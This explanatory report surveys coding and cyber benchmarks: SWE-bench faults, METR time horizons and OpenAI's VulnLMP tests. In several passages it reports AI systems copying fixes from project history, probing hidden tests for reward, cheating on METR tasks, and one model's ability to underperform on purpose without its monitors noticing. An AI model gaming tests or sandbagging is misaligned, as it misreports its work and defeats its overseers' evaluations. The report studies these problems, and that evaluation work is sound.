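In the first published results, from 2023, the best model was Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. It had no tool loop. A search program selected files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its repair from those. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the right files, it still solved only 4.8%, so poor search accounted for only a small part of its failures.

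GPT-4o scored 33.2% a year later, but the model, the scaffold and the tasks had all changed. On the original set of tasks, it scored half that. The choice of scaffold mattered at least as much then as the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with the best one.

Later scores on Verified are easier to compare because the tasks stayed the same. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and more sharply after that. *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares Mythos Preview's 93.9% with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. With 500 tasks, a 13-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

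Scaffolds still affect the results. According to Brand and Denain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 8 points from a custom scaffold, and one DeepSeek model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools but 57.6% in its developer's own test. Epoch AI reports that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

The slow progress before Mythos Preview led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or faults in the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

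In 49 of these, the tests pass only if the repair is written in one particular way. For example, in a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the maintainers' repair added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

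Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found difficult, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But o3 had solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests evidently do accept a working repair. As a share of all 500 tasks, the faulty ones come to

82/500 = 16.4%

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, or 418 tasks. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. It must have passed at least 52 of the faulty tasks, even if it solved all 418 sound ones. That would be strong evidence that it remembered the repairs.

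This conclusion is doubtful. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so agents may still pass some of them. An agent may guess a function's name from the project's other function names, or fix all three bugs by repairing the SymPy function thoroughly. A stronger model would probably do both more often. o3 may itself have passed some of the 82 tasks, because OpenAI's selection included tasks that o3 solved only some of the time.

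Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that the five leading agents of mid-2025 all failed. They rejected 14 and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty. If the true figure is 5%, an agent could legitimately score 95%, and Mythos Preview's score needs no special explanation.

The uncertain ceiling also makes task lengths estimated from these scores unreliable. A participant in *Claude Mythos system card preview* had a formula for estimating a model's 50% time horizon from its score. When the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, the estimate rose from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The participant had never published the method, because without a known ceiling the results "could really be anything". The formula also has to extrapolate a long way, because the set has only three tasks that take more than four hours.

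### Remembered repairs

OpenAI's second reason to give up on Verified was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its private reasoning, the model recalled the setting from around version 4.1 of Django.

The information about the setting could have come from Django's release notes rather than from SWE-bench. Recent documentation in a model's training data contains a great deal about how old projects later developed. This information still gives the model an unfair advantage, because the task uses a version of Django that predates the setting.

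OpenAI then looked for more direct evidence. It gave GPT-5 the description, repair and tests for each task, and let it question three other models over 15 turns to see what they could recall. A judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models knew some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair for the Django login bug from a fragment of the issue.
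- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number, and recalled details of the issue and the repair, including the line numbers.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much it raised their scores. Anthropic tried to estimate this for Mythos Preview by having a model judge how likely each repair was to come from memory. It then removed every task where a repair by any of the compared models looked memorized. At its main threshold, this cut 8% to 15% of the tasks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Memory therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole lead, although a check based on resemblance could miss a repair in which the model remembered one function name and wrote the rest itself.

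OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed" and repeats the older estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty.

### Answers in the project's history

Some agents could look up the repair instead of having to remember it. Developers keep their code in Git, a program that stores every earlier version of a project. The copy that an agent receives should end just before the repair, but some copies still included later versions, so an agent that searched the history could read the maintainers' solution.

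SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to hide the later history, but the code missed some of it. They described this as an ordinary bug and fixed it. It had gone unnoticed for a while partly because, as far as they could tell, only more recent models had exploited it. Epoch AI deletes all history newer than the issue and also blocks access to the internet, where the fixes are public.

In ordinary work, an agent should read a project's history, since it often explains why the code is the way it is. In the benchmark, the history becomes a shortcut only because the required repair already exists. Blocking access to it makes the score more trustworthy but also removes a tool that developers use.

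### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*. Every reference repair in it changes at least ten lines, and the average one changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) say that a task may take a professional hours or days.

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public. Another 858 stay private so that Scale AI can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from start-ups' private code. The public tasks use only projects with copyleft licences, which oblige people who distribute a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter companies from training on this code. OpenAI's memory test later found some traces of Pro in the models, but they were rarer than for Verified, and no model produced a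 complete repair from memory.

To prevent the naming problem seen in pylint, each Pro task also comes with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They also make the tasks less like real work, because someone has already made many of the design decisions.

#### A fast rise from a low start

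OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure is misleadingly low because it comes from GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.6% in the paper's main results, without the $2 limit. The gain from that score is 37 points instead of 57.

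The budget made an especially large difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 17.6% with the $2 limit and 42.7% in the main results. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of failed runs under the limit and classify each failure. About half of Sonnet 4's failures came from a full context window or from getting stuck in a loop. These two causes accounted for 8% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures, and most of its failed runs ended with a repair that didn't work.

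Scores were lower on the start-ups' private code, where Opus 4.1 came first with 17.8% and GPT-5 at high effort solved 15.7%. GPT-5's public score in the main results is 41.8%, which is 26 points higher. If the $2 limit also applied to the private tasks, the fair comparison is with GPT-5's public score under that limit, 25.9%, and the gap is about 10 points. The gap might come from harder private code, from memory of the public projects, or from both.

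#### Copied answers

Pro had the same weakness in its project histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from those histories. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents an open scientific model, describes altering the official environment before testing to prevent such copying.

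Training can encourage such shortcuts. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a personal blog post, cites a technical report by the Chinese developer Z.ai on its model GLM-5.2. During training, the model learned to earn rewards by reading protected files and probing the hidden tests. Z.ai added filters and a judge model to suppress this behavior, but according to the post, the behavior persisted in SWE-Bench Pro's standard environment.

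Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, reran Pro with stricter rules. Its harness removes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. The agent can download software packages but can't reach the rest of the internet. Cursor reports that the gap between scores with and without these rules is growing. Cursor has some stake in this finding because it has a competing benchmark built from private code, but its method is sound and other companies could easily repeat it.

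#### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI then audited Pro as it had audited Verified. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents with access to the code investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

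As in Verified, most of the faults are tests that are too strict or instructions that omit something the tests require. Some instructions also mislead the agent. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, while the agents chose it in only 4.1%.

Given these figures, the 80.3% score is hard to take at face value. It represents about 587 solved tasks, but by the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound and about 69 more have tests that are too easy. An agent that passed all of these would solve 551, so the other 36 successes must come from tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a reasonable repair fail. The agents' count leaves about 26 such successes. Lucky guesses, copied answers and overly strict reviewers could all have contributed, but the audit can't show how much each did.

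An independent audit of the whole public set was somewhat more favourable. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, finds that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, in some cases because the tests expect the exact class names the maintainers chose. The auditor reported the problem in the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing, because issues and pull requests come out of long conversations among people who already know the project. Writing new tasks would remove the main cause of the faults, and models would have no published repair to remember or copy. It would also cost far more per task than collecting pull requests.

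### Longer coding work

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer tasks from software engineering and related technical fields. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. Epoch AI limits each attempt on Verified to 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread from a cache, and models hardly ever reach those limits unless they are stuck in a loop. The average SWE-Marathon attempt is thus longer than the longest normal run on Verified, and about as long as Claude Opus 5.5's average attempt on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

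The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the 20 tasks when the paper came out in June 2026. With so few tasks, a score near 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way, so the benchmark can show that such work is hard but can't rank models with similar scores.

Agents attempted reward hacking in 13.8% of the runs. The designers expected this and, before the release, had people attack the tests and environments to find loopholes. A long run gives an agent more time to find the loopholes they missed.

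## Measuring task length in human working time

Most benchmark scores average short and long tasks together, so they don't show how long a task an agent can handle. METR measures this by timing people on the same tasks and estimating how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. For the leading models, it grew from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and according to press accounts of a November 2026 update, it is about a working week for the newest models. Horizons for higher success rates are much shorter, and the longest estimates depend on very few tasks.

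### From human times to a horizon

The original method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 were new, shorter tasks. The procedure has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them.
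2. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

The curve is a logistic function of log time, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes as

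P(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success probability falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h* and 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵝ is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β).

Suppose people need 10 minutes for one task, an hour for another and eight hours for a third. A model makes eight attempts at each and succeeds seven, five and two times. The best-fitting curve has a β of about 0.79. It crosses 50% success at about two hours and 80% at about 20 minutes, although none of the three tasks has either length.

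The two hours in this example and the 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon are both human working time. The model's own runs may have been much shorter.

The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

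Witkin criticizes the human times too, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If these people took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, the horizons of old and new models alike would be twice as long as they should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. But a bias that grew with task length would also distort the doubling time.

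### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed a simple theory of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error, one that ruins the attempt, in every minute of a task's human length. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

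P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would solve 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The theory also fixes the ratio of the two horizons, because success is 80% when

*t*/*h* = log(0.8)/log(0.5) = 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent, regardless of ability. This prediction can be compared with METR's figures for four models on its original tasks. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

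| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to the prediction, but Opus 4.5 is far from it. With a constant hazard, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times the actual figure. METR may have calculated the first row, which dates from March 2026, slightly differently from the others, which date from 2025. The 80% horizons are also imprecise because they lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly affects difficulty. Even with these caveats, a single half-life describes Opus 4.5 poorly.

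The difference matters most for very short and very long tasks. These are the success rates for Opus 4.5 under METR's formula, with β set to 0.58 to match its two horizons, and under a constant hazard:

| Human time | METR's formula | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 40% | 24% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks than the constant-hazard theory predicts, and should succeed more often on long ones. Ord has since abandoned the theory. According to Zhao, he now believes the hazard declines as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

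#### Different tasks or a changing risk?

The ratio alone can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are familiar to the agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and the other half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task, yet the average success rate falls to 80% for tasks of 21 minutes and 50% for tasks of just under two hours. That gives a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. Most failures on short tasks come from the unfamiliar half, while the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly familiar ones.

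Zhao shows that repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should equal the single-run success rate at two hours. This holds even if the hazard differs from task to task, as long as the mix of hazards is the same at both lengths. Likewise, the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon.

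In METR's data, the four-run horizon is longer than that. Zhao cites an analysis in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. All runs of the same task also had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

For the five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao's test contradicts both a constant and a falling hazard, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also points out that human time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for a model, which would be another explanation. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on several lengths of the same task. For now, we have good reason to doubt a single half-life, but little evidence on whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a run.

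### Recovering from errors

An error need not be fatal if the agent notices and repairs it. If an agent makes an error at a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of completing *n* steps without an unrepaired error is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error at 1% of steps and repairs none of them, its chance of completing 500 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. At the same error rate, the chance rises to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, if the agent repairs nine errors in ten, and to 95% if it repairs 99 in 100.

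METR's tests give full credit for such repairs because they score the final result of each attempt. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, which also shows why a small improvement in how consistently an agent checks its work can have a large effect on long tasks.

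Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites evidence that models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes change correct ones to wrong ones. If the agent that repairs nine errors in ten also makes one correct step in 1,000 wrong, its chance of completing 500 steps drops from 61% to 37%. A crash or a failed test gives the agent a reason to change something, but a general instruction to think again doesn't.

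The formula treats the steps as independent, but one error can lead to more. In experiments that the same paper cites, earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that didn't reason before answering. Qwen3, an open model, stayed fairly accurate up to turn 100 when it reasoned first. The experiments gave the models the knowledge and the plan, and so tested execution rather than planning.

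### Too few long tasks

METR's estimates became much less certain as models began to solve its hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) cites this interval and quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

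To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the shortage of long tasks and the use of estimated times as reasons not to take the 12-hour estimate literally.

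The shallow slope of the curve makes this problem worse. If a model had the same β as Opus 4.5 but solved 60% of the tasks at Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, its 50% horizon would be twice as long. Ten percentage points is about three of the 31 longest tasks, so a few lucky runs or faulty tests could look like several months of progress.

Claude Mythos Preview came next, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". METR gives only a lower bound because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%.

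He is right that a developer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours, a quarter of the lower bound on its 50% horizon. A 95% horizon would be much harder to measure, because if one task in 20 had a faulty test, even a perfect model might never reach 95%. Applying METR's formula to Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes, but this estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

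#### When a model cheats

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol was uncertain because the model cheated in some attempts. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

All the obvious ways to score a cheating attempt have drawbacks. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it can leave a set of tasks that is too easy, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

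The slope of the curve helps explain why the figures are so far apart. With the same slope as Opus 4.5, Sol's horizon would increase from 11.3 to 71 hours if its success rate on 11-hour tasks rose from 50% to about 75%. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond anything METR's tasks can measure. The strictest scoring is the most useful for estimating how much work the model will do as instructed, but it may understate what the model is capable of.

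### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

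*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This third-hand account omits the success rate, which is presumably METR's usual 50%.

The figure is plausible. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 42 hours in the five months between the releases of Mythos Preview and Astra. But 16 hours was a lower bound, and METR has since changed the tasks, so the close match may be a coincidence. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A working week would be near the top of that range.

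The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America suggests this is because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. If so, a horizon measured on such tasks will overstate how well a model does work that a program can't check.

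### Work inside AI companies

METR's original tasks also differed from ordinary work in ways that probably made them easier. According to a METR list quoted by Witkin, the tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents, and rarely required careful use of a limited resource or carried a penalty for mistakes. Measurements of real work are therefore a useful comparison.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

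Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each month has only two data points, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. But the pattern resembles METR's results for 2025, when the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon.

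Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine. He estimates that METR's chart implies horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and concludes that forecasts drawn from it greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

However, the 33-fold gap relies on a projection. Naam used current models' scores on a different index to estimate their METR horizon at about nine hours at 80% success. Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would presumably have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, so the true gap may be between 15-fold and 33-fold.

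Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used. METR's times are for a capable newcomer, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need, it would give a much shorter time than METR for the same task. The rest of the gap probably reflects how messy real work is, as Naam argues.

Agents' success depends on the type of work as well as its length, and a single time horizon for "research" doesn't show these differences. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

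### Horizons for security work

Researchers have applied METR's method to offensive security, where the tasks are to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In an early study, *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) combined five benchmarks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. Each model had a single attempt per task, which probably made the estimated horizon too short.

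Lyptus Research published a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks. According to *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, the tasks came from seven benchmarks, including CyberGym, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

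Opus 4.6's 3.2-hour horizon on Lyptus's security tasks is about a quarter of its horizon on METR's software tasks. The model may be worse at security, but the two studies also used different tasks and token budgets. When Lyptus raised the budget from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The Lyptus researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress.

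Some of that increase may come from extra attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt at each of those tasks and kept its earlier successes. Suppose that β is 1, that all tasks of the same length are equally hard and that the two attempts are independent. The second attempt would then multiply the horizon by 2.4 even with no increase in tokens, compared with the observed 3.4-fold increase. The actual effect was probably smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Rerunning all 291 tasks with the larger limit would separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the second attempt.

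AISI calculates its own horizons from what it calls narrow cyber tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking weak encryption. It assigns each task an estimate of how long an expert would need. AISI describes these horizons as inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, while they easily complete some that people find hard. It still uses them because they place models from different years on one scale, which shows the trend over time.

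AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is close to the lower of the two limits in the Lyptus study, so AISI's time horizons are likely to be well below those the same models could reach with more tokens. On 70 narrow tasks, with that limit and five attempts at each, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. Lyptus estimated a similar lag of 5.7 months for open models.

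## Multi-day vulnerability research run by developers

The security benchmarks described so far use known bugs. In real vulnerability research, nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find or how long the search will take. Developers also test agents under these conditions, running them for a day or more on widely used software. OpenAI has described two such tests. In the earlier one, VulnLMP, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found signs of serious bugs in well-protected programs but never turned one into a complete attack. In the later one, GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked a browser and an operating system, each in less than two days. OpenAI used both tests to decide whether its models had reached "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its safety rules.

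### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gives the definitions of two cybersecurity levels. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

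- It can find unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. A hardened system has extra protections that make its bugs difficult to exploit.

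A benchmark of known bugs can't test whether a model meets the first condition, because those bugs have already been found and maintainers have usually fixed them. OpenAI therefore needed a test on current software, with no answer key.

### VulnLMP

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes VulnLMP as the company's most open-ended internal test of cybersecurity risk. The agents work on real, hardened programs whose source code is available. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, two of the code bases in Sol's evaluation were Firefox and Chromium, on which Google builds Chrome. The scaffold has a large computing budget and can run many lines of investigation in parallel for long periods. The agents choose which parts of a program to examine, write their own tools and decide which results to pursue.

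In VulnLMP, a crash or a sanitizer report counts only as a lead. To earn more credit, an agent must supply material that reproduces the result, control runs, and proof of harm that a separate verifier independently obtains.

OpenAI hasn't published the individual checks, but they might work like this. Suppose an agent reports that a picture crashes a photo viewer. The verifier opens the picture in a fresh copy of the viewer, then opens an ordinary picture as a control. If both pictures crash the viewer, the copy is probably broken. If only the agent's picture does, the crash is real, but so far it only closes the viewer. The finding is much more serious if the picture can make the viewer reveal private data, which the verifier can also confirm.

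#### What the agents produced

GPT-5.5 and Sol both kept up their research for several days. They found inputs that crashed the programs, simplified those inputs, reproduced the crashes and wrote root-cause analyses. In the best runs, they gained limited control over part of a hardened program. Neither model produced a complete working attack.

OpenAI describes the two models' results in almost the same words, and gives no number of campaigns, crashes, confirmed bugs or correct root-cause analyses for either. The main difference it describes is that Sol used fewer tokens to tell promising leads from dead ends. In one case, Sol gained some control through a memory error that GPT-5.5 had only turned into a crash. A single example is weak evidence of a general improvement, especially since OpenAI chose which example to publish.

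OpenAI describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't explain whether people or other software redirected the agents. If experts sometimes moved an agent away from a dead end, the results overstate what it could have done alone. The models' failure to complete an attack is more informative because it happened even with supervision.

#### Choosing which leads to pursue

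OpenAI attributes the failures mainly to poor judgment about exploits. The agents searched broadly enough, but they struggled to decide which leads deserved a lot of work, to turn crashes into controlled effects, and to recognize bugs that could only stop a program.

A simple calculation shows why judgment can matter more than breadth. Suppose a search produces 100 leads, of which two could become serious attacks, and the agent has time to investigate ten. If it picks the ten at random, its chance of including at least one of the two is

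1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) = 19%

A search twice as broad, with 200 leads and four good ones, leaves the chance at 19%, because the agent still has time for only ten. But if the agent can narrow the original 100 leads to 20 without discarding either of the good ones, its chance rises to

1 − (10 × 9)/(20 × 19) = 76%

More computing power would also help if it let the agent investigate more leads. However, each investigation can be expensive, as the 300 runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed suggest. After picking a good lead, the agent still has to develop it into an attack.

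#### Using failure as evidence

OpenAI took the VulnLMP results as evidence that GPT-5.5 and Sol were High but not Critical. It applied Sol's result to two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, because they did worse than Sol on easier tests.

The result was also evidence that GPT-5.5 did not meet the second condition. In a separate OpenAI test of attacks on simulated networks, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, though one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below Critical, because it had done poorly in other tests at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities.

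Failure in these tests is weaker evidence about a model's ability than success is. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound because longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more ability. VulnLMP's large budget reduces this problem, but outsiders can't judge by how much without knowing the number of runs.

Such conclusions may be harder to defend for newer models. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI hasn't reported any sign that Astra did so in its cybersecurity tests, but a failed run is less reassuring if the model could have failed on purpose undetected.

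#### Comparing Sol with Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI published VulnLMP results only for its own models, so they can't show how Sol compares at this work with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The nearest comparisons come from tests run on both companies' models. SecurityWeek reports that Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third of the output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites an independent AISI test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

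Sol could match Mythos Preview at exploiting known bugs, but it produced no complete attack when it had to find the bugs itself in current, hardened software. A high score on ExploitBench is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a test like VulnLMP.

### GPT-6 Astra's expert-led runs

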